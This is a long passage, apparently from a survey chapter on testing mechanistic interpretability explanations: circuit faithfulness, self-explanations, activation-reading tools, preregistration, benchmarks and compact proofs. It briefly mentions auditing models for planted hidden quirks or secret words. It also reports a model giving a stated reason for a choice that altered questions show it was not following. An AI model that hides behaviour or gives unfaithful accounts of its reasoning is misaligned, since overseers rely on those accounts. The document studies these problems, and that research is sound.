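Suppose a researcher predicts that ablating a head will lower the logit difference. To use invented numbers, this has a 90 percent chance of happening if the explanation is true and a 60 percent chance if it is false. The ratio is 1.5, so success is weak evidence for the explanation. A more specific prediction, that the logit of "Mary" will fall by about 1 and the logit of "John" will stay the same, might have an 80 percent chance if the explanation is true and a 10 percent chance if it is false, for a ratio of 8. A researcher who writes the explanation after seeing the result can find a version that fits whatever happened. The chance of a fit is then close to 100 percent whether the explanation is true or false, so the ratio is about 1 and the fit is almost no evidence.

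### Four ways a test can be new

A prediction can be new in several ways, and each exposes a different kind of mistake.

| What is new | Example for the IOI circuit | Mistake it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts of the same kind | Different names in the same 15 templates | The explanation fits only the sentences studied |
| Altered prompts | A third name, or a different sentence structure | The explanation depends on the templates |
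| The model's own errors | Sentences after which GPT-2 small prefers "John" | The explanation describes the task instead of the model |
| Interventions | Forcing a name mover head to attend to "John" | The explanation gets the right answers by the wrong steps |

The easiest test is to predict behaviour on held-out prompts of the same kind. An explanation that holds for a thousand sentences from 15 templates will almost certainly hold for the next thousand. Similarly, a label that predicts a single unit's activations on some text will almost certainly predict them on more text from the same source. The other tests are usually harder, but an explanation that passes one may fail others. For example, a circuit might predict the effects of interventions well on the original templates but fail on any other sentence.

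### Simplified models that failed on new data

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) showed in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* how much results can differ between familiar and altered inputs. They trained small two-layer transformers to choose the right closing bracket in strings of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to 10 levels of nesting. The models chose correctly every time for familiar patterns of opening and closing, almost every time for new patterns, and about 75 percent of the time for strings with deeper nesting than they had seen in training.

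The models seemed to use a simple method, in which the first layer calculated how deeply nested each position was and the second attended to the most recent bracket that was still open. The researchers compressed the second layer's queries and keys, the lists of numbers that determine where its attention head attends, into a few dimensions. This is a common way to make a head's behaviour easier to see. They then ran the model with the compressed versions in place of the originals.

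The simplified model, with only four dimensions, made nearly the same predictions as the original on new strings with familiar patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, the original still answered almost perfectly, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Anyone relying on the simplified model would have wrongly expected the original to fail in those cases.

Another simplification was misleading in the opposite direction, because it would have made the original model look more reliable than it was. When the researchers made the head attend only to its highest-scoring bracket, the simplified model matched the original on every test except the one with deeper nesting, where it did slightly better.

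The compressed version seems to have kept track of whether the nesting depth was odd or even, which was enough for familiar strings, but lost some finer distinctions. The researchers chose the dimensions using training strings, so information that mattered mainly for other strings was easy to lose. They note that including unfamiliar strings when choosing the dimensions might narrow the gap.

A similar problem appeared in four-layer models trained to complete Java code. Simplified versions agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, although deeper nesting in Java made no clear difference. The gap was largest when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one attention head, which appeared to be an induction head, reduced agreement on such names to 75 percent for Java and as little as 61 percent for the other languages.

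The models were small, and the researchers simplified only one head at a time. The result is easier to interpret because the simplified versions were working models, not written explanations, so nobody had to decide what they predicted. Friedman and colleagues compare the problem to one in neuroscience, where researchers used to study the retina with simple bars and grids. Some retinal neurons respond only when an object moves differently from its background, so those experiments could not have revealed what these neurons do.

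### Reproducing the model's mistakes

An account of how to do a task correctly will predict most of what a good model does, even if the model does the task differently, so the model's errors are a better test of the account. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, from September 2026, tested whether circuits make the same errors as the models they are supposed to explain.

For IOI, the researchers generated 100,000 test sentences and compared the logits GPT-2 small gave the two names. The model preferred the wrong name in 884 sentences. They measured how often each circuit chose the same name as the model, separately for the model's right and wrong answers. They tested the original 26-head circuit and circuits from three automated methods, ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning. The table shows the results with mean ablation.

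| Circuit | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original, built by hand | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 98.3% | 11.4% |

With only two possible answers, random guessing would reproduce half of the model's errors. All four circuits reproduced fewer, because they usually gave the right name when the model gave the wrong one. This doesn't show in the overall figures, where the hand-built circuit agrees with the model on almost 99 percent of all sentences and has a normalised faithfulness score of 0.956.

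All three automated methods searched for circuits that matched the model's full range of output probabilities, including on sentences where the model was wrong. In a separate experiment with ACDC, the researchers gave errors half of the total weight in the search. Agreement on errors rose from 9.3 to 37.0 percent, but agreement on right answers fell from 98.7 to 91.0 percent.

One benign explanation is that the model makes its errors when the logits of two names are almost equal, so a tiny difference between the circuit and the model can reverse the choice. To test this, the researchers matched each error with a correct answer that the model had preferred by about the same margin, and compared the circuit's agreement with the model on the two groups.

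| Circuit | Gap on all sentences | Gap after matching margins |
|---|---|---|
| Original, built by hand | 84.3 points | 80.1 points |
| ACDC | 85.5 points | 79.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 57.4 points | 39.5 points |
| Edge Pruning | 86.9 points | 81.9 points |

Narrow margins explain little of the gap between right answers and errors for most of these circuits, but they explain more of it for some other tasks. On one set of multiple-choice science questions, a small circuit in Llama 3.1 8B agreed with 80.0 percent of the model's right answers, but only 46.7 percent of the right answers whose margins matched those of the errors. It reproduced 54.9 percent of the errors, so it was no worse at errors than at equally close right answers. Some circuits for the docstring task, which involves completing notes in computer code, also reproduced errors about as well as right answers. Circuits therefore often,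 but not always, reproduce errors less well than right answers.

### What the IOI circuit left out

The researchers next looked for heads that would restore the missing errors. They searched 3,574 possible additions to the hand-built circuit, each one head at one kind of position in the sentence, and chose 63. They then tested the extended circuit, without further changes, on 26,000 new sentences, 225 of which the model got wrong.

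The original circuit reproduced 14.2 percent of these errors and the extended one reproduced 75.1 percent. Agreement on right answers fell slightly, from 99.34 to 98.93 percent, though the drop was about twice as large on another fresh set of 5,200 sentences. Extensions with the same structure but randomly chosen heads reproduced between 17.3 and 41.3 percent of the errors. Making the original circuit slightly favour the repeated name on every sentence reproduced 20.4 percent. The extension therefore did more than add heads or push the circuit towards wrong answers.

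The extended circuit also revealed that the object being given can affect which name the model outputs. The usual account of IOI, in which the model finds the name that occurs twice and outputs the other one, doesn't include this effect. The extended circuit reproduced 137 errors that the original circuit had not. In these sentences, the researchers replaced what the added heads took from the object word, such as "bone", with what they would have taken from "snack". This restored the right name in 107 cases. When the researchers held the outputs of the S-inhibition heads fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. The object word therefore seems to affect which name the S-inhibition heads suppress.

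The researchers don't know which property of the object word has this effect. They also chose the 63 added heads for their ability to reproduce errors, so the success on new sentences supports the choice of heads more than any explanation of what those heads do. They regard reproducing errors as a necessary but insufficient test, because a circuit could make the same errors for other reasons.

### Counterfactual simulatability

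Altered inputs can also test explanations written in ordinary language. Counterfactual simulatability is how much an explanation helps someone predict what the model does on such inputs. If a model says that eagles can fly because "all birds can fly", a reader should expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it does, the explanation is a good one of the model, even though it is false about birds.

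Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, tested explanations that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave for their own answers. For each explanation, a language model wrote related questions, and people judged what answer the explanation implied. They set aside questions for which it implied no answer. The researchers then calculated two scores:

precision = (questions on which the model gave the implied answer) / (questions with an implied answer)

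generality = 1 − (average similarity between questions with an implied answer)

Generality matters because an explanation that covers only near-copies of the original question can be precise without being very informative.

In one example, GPT-4 said it would be hard to find a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because most people in Morocco don't eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer for pork belly, but GPT-4 said pork belly would not be hard to find. Precision on yes-or-no questions was about 80 percent, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. How plausible people found an explanation did not correlate with its precision. As a check on the method, the researchers made a model defend answers it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83.4 to 38.2 percent.

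This design doesn't show how much the explanation contributed, because someone who saw only the model's original answer might have predicted the new answers equally well. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore had language models make each prediction both without and with the explanation. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

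gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the rise in prediction accuracy divided by the largest rise possible, so going from 80 to 86 percent is a gain of 0.06 / 0.20, or 30 percent. Across 18 models and seven sets of questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, the gain ranged from 11 to 37 percent. Models' own explanations helped more than other models' explanations of the same answers. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used a similar before-and-after design with human participants as well as models.

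Between about 5 and 15 percent of the explanations misled all five of the models making predictions. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and gave as its reason the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men. The stated principle fitted the first answer, and only the altered question showed that the model was not following it.

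### Whether interpretability tools improve predictions

The studies by Chen and Mayne tested models' statements about themselves. In August 2026, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues applied the same idea to tools that read a model's activations (*Would This Change Your Answer?*). They built CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a system that finds unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations and runs experiments to discover what caused it.

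CHIVE collects 30 responses from a model to each of thousands of prompts. An investigating model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, picks out strange behaviour and writes a yes-or-no question that identifies it. It then edits the prompt in various ways and collects 30 new responses to each version. Another model answers the yes-or-no question for each response, to measure how often the behaviour still occurs. Finally, a judge scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

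In one case, an investigator asked Gemma 3 27B to explain code containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by its first input, rounds down and adds its second input, so randomNum(10, 2) gives a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names had evidently caused it. Showing the function without the surrounding code made almost no difference.

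The researchers turned such experiments into claims for another model to judge. Each claim was that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out anything in between. The claim about renaming the inputs is true. The false claims are also plausible, because they come from ideas the investigator thought worth testing. The labels come from measurements, so they don't depend on whether the investigator's written explanation was correct.

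A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, then estimated the probability that each claim was true. In the baseline condition, it saw only the claim and the transcript of the conversation. In the others, it could also make up to five calls to one of three tools:

- An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in English.
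- A sparse autoencoder lists the features active at a chosen token, with a label for each. The predictor saw the top 15.

The table shows the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. The score, AUROC, is the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen true claim than to a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1.

| Information | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
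|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two tools lowered Gemini's considerably. The tools also didn't help for a second model, Qwen3-8B. More tool calls, more tokens per call and better prompts made no improvement. Nor did restoring the claims that the researchers had filtered out because their causes were vague or the edits changed several things at once.

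The tools did influence the predictors. The NLA changed Opus's verdict on 16 percent of the true claims and 10 percent of the false ones, usually to a prediction that the edit would make no difference. This made Opus more likely to reject claims, but no better at telling true ones from false ones. Its accuracy fell from 73 to 63 percent on true claims and rose from 74 to 81 percent on false ones.

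One likely reason is that the tools describe what is in the activations but rarely how one thing affects another. Another model read the NLA descriptions that the predictor had seen for 479 true claims and found an explicit statement of the relevant cause for only three. Weaker hints were common, but they mostly repeated what was already clear from the transcript.

Some NLA descriptions were also misleading. Gemma once filled in the name of a Twitch channel, "xqc", that the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The NLA descriptions mentioned famous streamers, which fits the output because xqc is one. This led the predictor to conclude wrongly that changing the default setting would have no effect. Without the descriptions, it had leaned slightly towards the right answer.

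### How much the null result shows

The result applies only to explanations of behaviour. Claims in CHIVE are about how an edit to the prompt changes the response, not which components are responsible. A tool could correctly describe a model's internal state without helping anyone predict the effect of an edit.

The researchers also let the predictors read activations but not change them or edit the prompt. A predictor that could edit the prompt would run the experiment it was supposed to predict, and changing activations would come close to doing the same. This restriction ruled out steering and activation patching, which are among the best ways to find causes. Some claims may be impossible to predict without running the experiment, so nobody knows how high a score the tools could have reached.

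All three tools had helped in earlier studies, where researchers trained a hidden quirk into a model and asked an investigator to find it. Karvonen and colleagues think those cases are easier because the quirk appears in the activations as something unrelated to the prompt. For instance, if a model is hiding a secret word, an investigator can look for active concepts that don't appear in the conversation. In ordinary behaviour, the cause is usually part of the prompt, so it stands out less.

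Anthropic uses such tools to assess new models, often for questions that experiments on the prompt cannot answer, such as whether a model knew it was hiding something. Karvonen and colleagues say that their result neither validates nor rules out this use, and that any causal claim based on the tools is only suggestive. They also recommend separating what a tool revealed from what readers could already learn from the transcript.

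Supporters of these tools often say they are mainly useful for suggesting hypotheses. To test this, the researchers took four cases in which an NLA had led Anthropic to an explanation, including the English prompts that received Russian answers. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without giving the cause and asked for five guesses at it. For every case and both models, the accepted cause was among the first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. This suggests the explanations were easier to guess than they seemed. However, the test covered only four cases, and the people who described the behaviours already knew the causes and may have hinted at them.

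In another experiment, the researchers trained two Qwen models on CHIVE's written explanations and asked them to explain their own behaviour in new cases. These self-explanations helped weaker models predict the effects of edits but made the strongest models less accurate, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. Mayne and colleagues had found that self-explanations help with prediction. The results may differ because Mayne and colleagues asked about simple classifications, while CHIVE is used to find odd behaviour in open-ended conversations.

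### Predicting which feature matters

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that causal relationships might be visible only in a model's weights or circuits, not in its activations. A small experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) supports this idea.

Anthropic's researchers found two features in a Claude model that seemed to represent green. Both were active on similar text and raised the logits of words related to green. Both were also active when the researchers asked the model for the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

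Their connections to later features explained the difference. The feature that mattered was linked to features for naming colours, including one that makes the model output "green". The other was linked to features for the numerical codes that web pages use for colours. This suggested a new test, in which the researchers asked the model for the code for green and suppressed the second feature. The answer changed from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

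To see whether this works more generally, they collected 10 groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, suppressing only one of the features affected the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features by how likely they were to be the one that mattered. The score is

normalised rank = (rank of the right feature − 1) / (number of features − 1)

A perfect ranking scores 0 and a random one scores 0.5 on average.

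| Information about each feature | Average normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Text that activates it most | 0.457 |
| The same, plus the words it favours | 0.446 |
| Text that activates it most, plus its connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Opus did barely better than chance when given only the examples that researchers normally use to label a feature. Information about connections helped, but the predictions were still poor. The test somewhat favours connections, because the researchers chose features that looked alike by the usual measures. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 10 groups, and Anthropic presents the work as preliminary.

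### Swapping in an explanation from another case

An explanation may improve predictions for reasons that have little to do with the case it describes. For example, it might remind the predictor of general facts or make it think more carefully. *Predictive Credit* (Ning, Li and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a way to separate these effects.

The study was about machine-learning experiments, not circuits. An AI agent explained why a planned change to a program should affect its performance. A language model then forecast the size of the effect under three conditions. It saw only a description of the experiment, the description with the matching explanation, or the description with an explanation from another experiment. If E is the average error in each condition, the explanation deserves credit only if both of these are positive:

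gain over description = E(description only) − E(matching explanation)

gain from matching = E(other explanation) − E(matching explanation)

The researchers fixed the explanations, forecasts and rules for judging them before looking at the results of 336 experiments. They could not confirm that the explanations deserved credit in any of three settings. The table shows one of these settings, in which programs predicted the biological effects of chemicals.

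| Explanation shown | Average error | Average difference between two forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0206 | 0.0100 |
| Matching | 0.0204 | 0.0036 |
| From another experiment | 0.0202 | 0.0041 |

With either explanation, repeated forecasts of the same result agreed much more closely but were no more accurate, so the closer agreement was not a sign of better understanding.

The researchers also checked whether the forecasting model could use a good explanation. In 40 artificial tasks, a true note about the underlying pattern reduced the average error from 6.4 to 3.8 percentage points, and a false note raised it to 8.2. This makes it less likely that they found no benefit simply because the model couldn't use explanations.

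The result depends strongly on which mismatched explanation is used for comparison. In the chemical experiments, it came from a case with the same planned change and the same amount of data, so it may have been almost as accurate as the matching explanation. In another setting, it came from a different kind of change, and the matching explanation did better on one measure, though its advantage over no explanation was still uncertain.

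The same design would work for circuits. A predictor could forecast the effect of ablating certain heads in GPT-2 small when given no explanation, the published account of IOI, or a version of that account with the roles of two groups of heads swapped. If the swapped version helped as much as the published one, the benefit would not come from the details of the account. None of the studies described here has tried this.

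### What to fix before a circuit study

Researchers can make predictions more convincing by preregistering them, which means recording them publicly before collecting the data. For a study like the one on IOI, they would first explore the model freely and then record:

- the model, the behaviour, how they will generate new prompts and which prompts they will exclude
- the exact heads and connections in the circuit, and what each is supposed to do
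- each intervention, the replacement activations, and the direction and rough size of the expected effect
- the score, the number of prompts, and a baseline such as random circuits or a predictor without the explanation
- the results that would count against the explanation

For example, researchers could predict that forcing head 9.9 to attend to "John" will raise the logit of "John" on at least 90 percent of 1,000 new sentences. A prediction that the head "plays a role in name copying" would be much harder to disprove.

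A few recent studies have done something close to this. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) looked for the parts of the language model Mamba-2 that cause an effect called the state sink. The researchers fixed their interventions and main predictions in advance, dated two later additions, and labelled the analyses they added during revision as post hoc. They also repeated 102 of their tests on different text and found that one result, about line breaks, held only for the original dataset.

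*Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules a model keeps during training, lists every prediction as passed, failed or impossible to score, and does not count unscoreable predictions as successes. The researchers also trained models from three additional random starting points and left them unexamined for a later replication.

Preregistration also makes it harder to hide failures. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), which is about combining trained models rather than circuits, made 14 predictions and stated its confidence in each beforehand. Seven held, four failed and three had mixed results. Without preregistration, the paper could have presented the same results as a coherent story. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) reports the opposite of its prediction about a geometric property of sparse autoencoder features. *Scoring Explanations Without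 Reading Them* (2026) lists the analyses that were not preregistered, so readers can treat them with more caution.

Researchers can preregister a prediction that almost any explanation would get right. They could also run the experiment privately before registering the prediction. This is a particular concern in interpretability, where many experiments take only minutes on a public model. Testing on new prompts doesn't help much if the researchers can generate similar ones at will. A stronger test would let someone else choose the interventions after the researchers have published their explanation.

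### Accurate predictions without the mechanism

One objection to all these tests is that someone can predict a model's behaviour well without knowing the mechanism. Someone who has never looked inside GPT-2 small can predict its choice between the two names more than 99 percent of the time by always picking the one that appears once. The transcript-only predictors in CHIVE also did well without access to activations.

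A correction can also improve a circuit's predictions of a model's errors without identifying anything the circuit left out. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* made such a correction to a circuit for multiple-choice questions by adding a fixed amount to the logit of each answer letter. On 169 held-out questions, agreement with the model's errors rose from 38.5 to 62.8 percent, and agreement on right answers also improved.

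Predictions about features face a similar problem. In their survey of how networks store features, Shi, Li and colleagues cite sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests, including one that measures how well a feature's written description predicts when the feature is active.

The objection is correct for predictions of ordinary behaviour, but it is weaker for interventions inside the model. An account of the heads implies a result for an experiment in which researchers make head 9.9 attend to "John", and that prediction could be wrong, whereas the rule "pick the name that occurs once" implies nothing about the experiment. Rival accounts may still predict the same result, as the two interpretations of neurons P and Q did for ordinary inputs, so researchers need to choose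 interventions for which the predictions differ.

An explanation can be accurate but useless for prediction. Chen and colleagues point out that a model's complete weights describe it perfectly, but nobody can work out its answers by reading them. People may make poor predictions from an explanation because it is too complicated for them to use, so a failed prediction is evidence against the explanation only when the explanation clearly implied a different result.

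## Checks against a known mechanism or a proof

An explanation of a trained model is hard to check when nobody knows the correct one. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing their methods on networks whose mechanism they already know. They can also use an explanation to prove something about a network, which works only if the explanation is accurate enough.

### Networks with an answer key

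Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, turns a program into a transformer. The researcher writes a short program in a language whose operations match what transformers can do, such as collecting information from certain positions or converting one value into another. Tracr then sets the weights without training. Collecting steps become attention heads, converting steps become MLPs, and each variable in the program gets its own part of the residual stream.

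A researcher who knows which connections the program uses can easily score a method that looks for them. Suppose the program uses 20 connections and the method returns 25, of which 15 are correct. Its precision is 15/25, or 60 percent, and its recall is 15/20, or 75 percent. Even when the program is known, however, different ablations can give conflicting results. In a network from Tracr, Miller and colleagues found that one connection looked essential under zero ablation and unnecessary under resample ablation.

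Compiled networks are also much tidier than trained ones, which often spread one concept over many neurons and use each neuron for several concepts. InterpBench (Gupta et al., 2024) is a set of trained networks that still contain a specified circuit. The researchers assign each step of an algorithm to a component of the network. During training, they copy a component's activations from one run into another and penalise the network if its output differs from what the algorithm would give after the same swap. They also penalise it if swaps outside the circuit change the output.

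### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Ordinary language models have no known mechanism to check an explanation against, so a benchmark that includes them must score explanations in other ways. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers four tasks and five models, with one track for finding circuits and another for finding where a model stores a particular variable.

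*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes the scoring in a competition that used the benchmark. In the circuit track, entrants submit circuits of several sizes, or importance scores from which the organisers can build them. The score is the area under a curve of faithfulness against circuit size, so a method does well if even its small circuits reproduce the model's behaviour. This doesn't check whether the circuit is the right one, and it has the usual weaknesses of faithfulness scores, such as dependence on the type of ablation.

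The other track comes closer to having a right answer. Researchers name a variable in advance, such as whether the names in an IOI sentence come in the order ABBA or ABAB. Entrants submit a location in the model and a way of splitting the activations there into features. The organisers then change the variable at that location and check whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. They know what the correct output is after each change, but they don't know whether the model normally uses the variable.

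Mueller and colleagues found that the best methods for finding circuits either estimate each component's effect on the output or learn which components to keep. Distributed alignment search (DAS) did best at finding variables, while features from sparse autoencoders did no better than plain neurons. DAS was likely to have some advantage, because it searches for a direction that produces the expected change, which is close to what the variable-finding track measures. The poor result for sparse autoencoders is more informative, because useful features ought to beat the neuron baseline.

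Competition entrants improved on the circuit scores by combining several methods and removing components whose effects were unstable. For variables, methods that used non-linear functions made substantial gains. These gains should be interpreted with some caution, because Sutter and colleagues showed that a sufficiently flexible non-linear mapping can match an algorithm to a network that doesn't use it.

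### From built networks to ordinary ones

A method that can't find a circuit someone put in a network probably won't find one that arose in training. Success on built networks is weaker evidence that the method works on trained ones, because the builders choose mechanisms that can be written as short programs, and a language model may have no mechanism that simple. The builders also decide which components count as steps, so the true answer is already in the terms the method uses.

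InterpBench deals better with the objection that compiled weights look unnatural than with the objection that someone chose the mechanism. Similarly, tools for reading activations helped investigators find quirks that researchers had planted, but not the causes of natural behaviour. Built networks are therefore most useful for ruling out methods and for identifying what kind of mistake a method makes.

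### Proving how accurate a model is

Explanations can also be checked without a known mechanism. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy, meaning a minimum share of all possible inputs that the network gets right.

Running a small network on every input proves its exact accuracy, but this proof is very long and requires no understanding of the network. Someone who knows how the network works should be able to write a shorter proof that skips most of the inputs. If their explanation is accurate, the shorter proof should still give a bound close to the true accuracy.

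The proofs have a general part and a part specific to one network. The general part shows that a certain calculation C never overstates the accuracy of any network M of the same design:

C(M) ≤ true accuracy of M

The specific part is a run of C on the network's weights, and the researchers measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in that run. A wrong explanation can only produce a weak guarantee, such as "at least 0 percent", not a false one, because C computes the guarantee as if everything the explanation leaves out did as much harm as possible.

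### What the proofs cost

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLPs, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Its attention to a number is about 3.4 times its attention to the next number down, so the largest usually gets most of the attention.

There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. A proof of medium length uses the fact that the head outputs a weighted average of what it collects. Roughly, if the network is right on both 50, 7, 7, 30 and 50, 12, 12, 30, it must also be right on 50, 7, 12, 30. The proof therefore needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers. It also relies on the finding that the order of the numbers hardly matters, and assumes the worst order each time.

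Even shorter proofs use the rest of the explanation. For example, they treat all numbers well below the largest as a group and assume that the head copies the most harmful one. The table shows averages over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with up to three different numbers | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.31% |
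| Use the rest of the explanation | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 34.9% |

The medium proof takes about four million times less compute than running every input, and its bound is less than five percentage points weaker. The last two rows show how better understanding can improve a bound with about the same compute. When two parts of a calculation depend on the same number, a crude proof takes the worst case for each part separately, so it may assume that the number is 5 in one part and 60 in the other. The refinement reduces this error by separating out each part's average, which works well when the part varies little around that average, and the researchers knew from their explanation where that was true.

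They also compared the bounds that the same type of proof gave for different networks. Some of the proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of each number. These proofs tended to give tighter bounds for networks that came closer to meeting this assumption, which supports the idea that a bound measures faithfulness. But even in the clearest case, the relationship accounted for only 41 percent of the variation in the bounds.

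The main obstacle is noise in the four matrices that determine where the head attends. Each matrix has a simple main pattern plus small irregularities, which mostly don't build up in the real network. A proof that simplifies each matrix separately has to allow for the worst combination of these irregularities. This worst-case error is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the bound is useless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. Larger models have many more layers where this problem can occur, and the study didn't cover MLPs or LayerNorm.

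*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for grading mechanistic explanations from any source, because they reward both accuracy and simplicity. An explanation can get a good grade and still include false claims, because the proof uses only the parts that help to bound accuracy. A researcher could add any other interpretation without changing the calculation.

### Two accounts of group arithmetic

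Compact proofs helped resolve a dispute between two well-supported explanations of networks that learn to combine rearrangements. Each network receives two rearrangements and has to output the single one with the same effect as doing both in order. For instance, swapping the first two of five cards and then reversing the row turns ABCDE into BACDE and then EDCAB, so the correct output is the rearrangement that turns ABCDE directly into EDCAB. Five cards have 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible pairs. Mathematicians call a set of operations that combine in this way a group.

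Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the networks multiply matrices. Each rearrangement a has a matrix ρ(a), and multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix for the combined rearrangement. On their account, the network takes three steps:

1. It looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b) for the two inputs.
2. It multiplies them to get ρ(ab).
3. For each possible answer c, it calculates the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), which is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal, and uses it as the logit.

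Here c⁻¹ is the rearrangement that undoes c. If c is the right answer, undoing it puts every card back in place, which makes the trace as large as possible. Rotations illustrate this, since the matrix for a rotation through an angle θ has trace 2 cos θ, which is largest when θ is 0 and nothing moves.

The evidence for this account looked strong. In the main network, two sets of matrices accounted for 84.8 percent of the variation in the logits, and keeping only that part cut the loss by 70 percent. Chughtai and colleagues could recover the matrices ρ(ab) from the activations. Removing the more important set from the neurons raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing. Removing what the account treats as noise did no harm. They found similar evidence in networks trained on seven different groups.

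Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same set-up but reached a different conclusion. They noticed that most neurons receive only a few distinct values, which depend on simple facts about each rearrangement. Suppose the first rearrangement moves a card from position 1 to position k, and the second moves a card from position j to position 5. Together they move a card from 1 to 5 exactly when j equals k. A neuron can detect this by receiving one of the numbers −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 for k and the negative of the corresponding number for j, so that the two cancel when j equals k.

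A positive sum activates the neuron, and the network uses this activation as evidence that the combined rearrangement does not move a card from 1 to 5. A negative sum becomes 0, so neurons with the signs reversed must handle those cases. Enough of these facts together identify the answer. Mathematicians call a set of rearrangements that share such a fact a coset.

Stander and colleagues found this pattern in more than 99 percent of neurons. To explain the earlier evidence, they proved that counting the cosets shared by the right answer and a candidate gives scores that correlate with the traces, so the logits could look like traces even if the network never multiplied matrices. They found no sign of matrix multiplication except in one very simple case. They then tested their own account by interfering with 128 networks, and every result was as they expected.

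### A test that didn't distinguish the accounts

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) ran the same interventions on networks that add numbers modulo 53. (This is a different team from the Wu and colleagues who defended DAS.) Because 53 is prime, this group has no useful cosets, so these networks can't be using the coset method. The table shows average accuracy.

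| Intervention | Five cards | Remainders of 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.6% |
| Exchange the encodings of the two inputs | 1% | 4% |
| Reverse the sign of one encoding | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100% | 99.7% |
| Stop neurons from setting negative sums to zero, and use their size instead | 100% | 99.9% |
| Add noise that averages +1 | 88% | 50% |
| Add noise that averages −1 | 98% | 83% |

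The sizes of some effects differ, but the directions are the same. Stander and colleagues had noted that using the size of negative sums improved the loss, which they called a very strange property that didn't follow from matrix multiplication. Doing so also improved the loss in the networks with no useful cosets. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but the fact that it passed is only weak evidence for it. The second set of networks served as a null baseline, which the original study lacked.

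Wu and colleagues also found gaps in both explanations. Chughtai and colleagues hadn't shown how a layer of neurons, which can only add its inputs and set negative sums to zero, multiplies two matrices. Stander and colleagues hadn't said which of the many possible sets of cancelling numbers the network uses. Some of these sets would nearly cancel when they shouldn't, causing the network to make mistakes. Stander and colleagues also left out a large constant that the network adds to each logit.

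### The unified account and its proof

The new account starts from a small set of arrows, or vectors. For five cards, the simplest version has five evenly spaced arrows in a four-dimensional space, and every rearrangement of the cards moves these arrows onto one another. The network has neurons for each of the 25 pairs of arrows, b and b′. For inputs x and y, together they give a possible answer z the score

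score(z) = −Σ [b · ρ(z)b′] × ReLU[b · ρ(x)a − a · ρ(y)b′]

The sum runs over all pairs, a is a fixed vector, the dot multiplies two vectors to give a number, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Because the inputs only reorder the arrows, the score depends only on how z differs from the right answer. An ideal network of this kind therefore scores the right answer higher by the same margin on all 14,400 input pairs.

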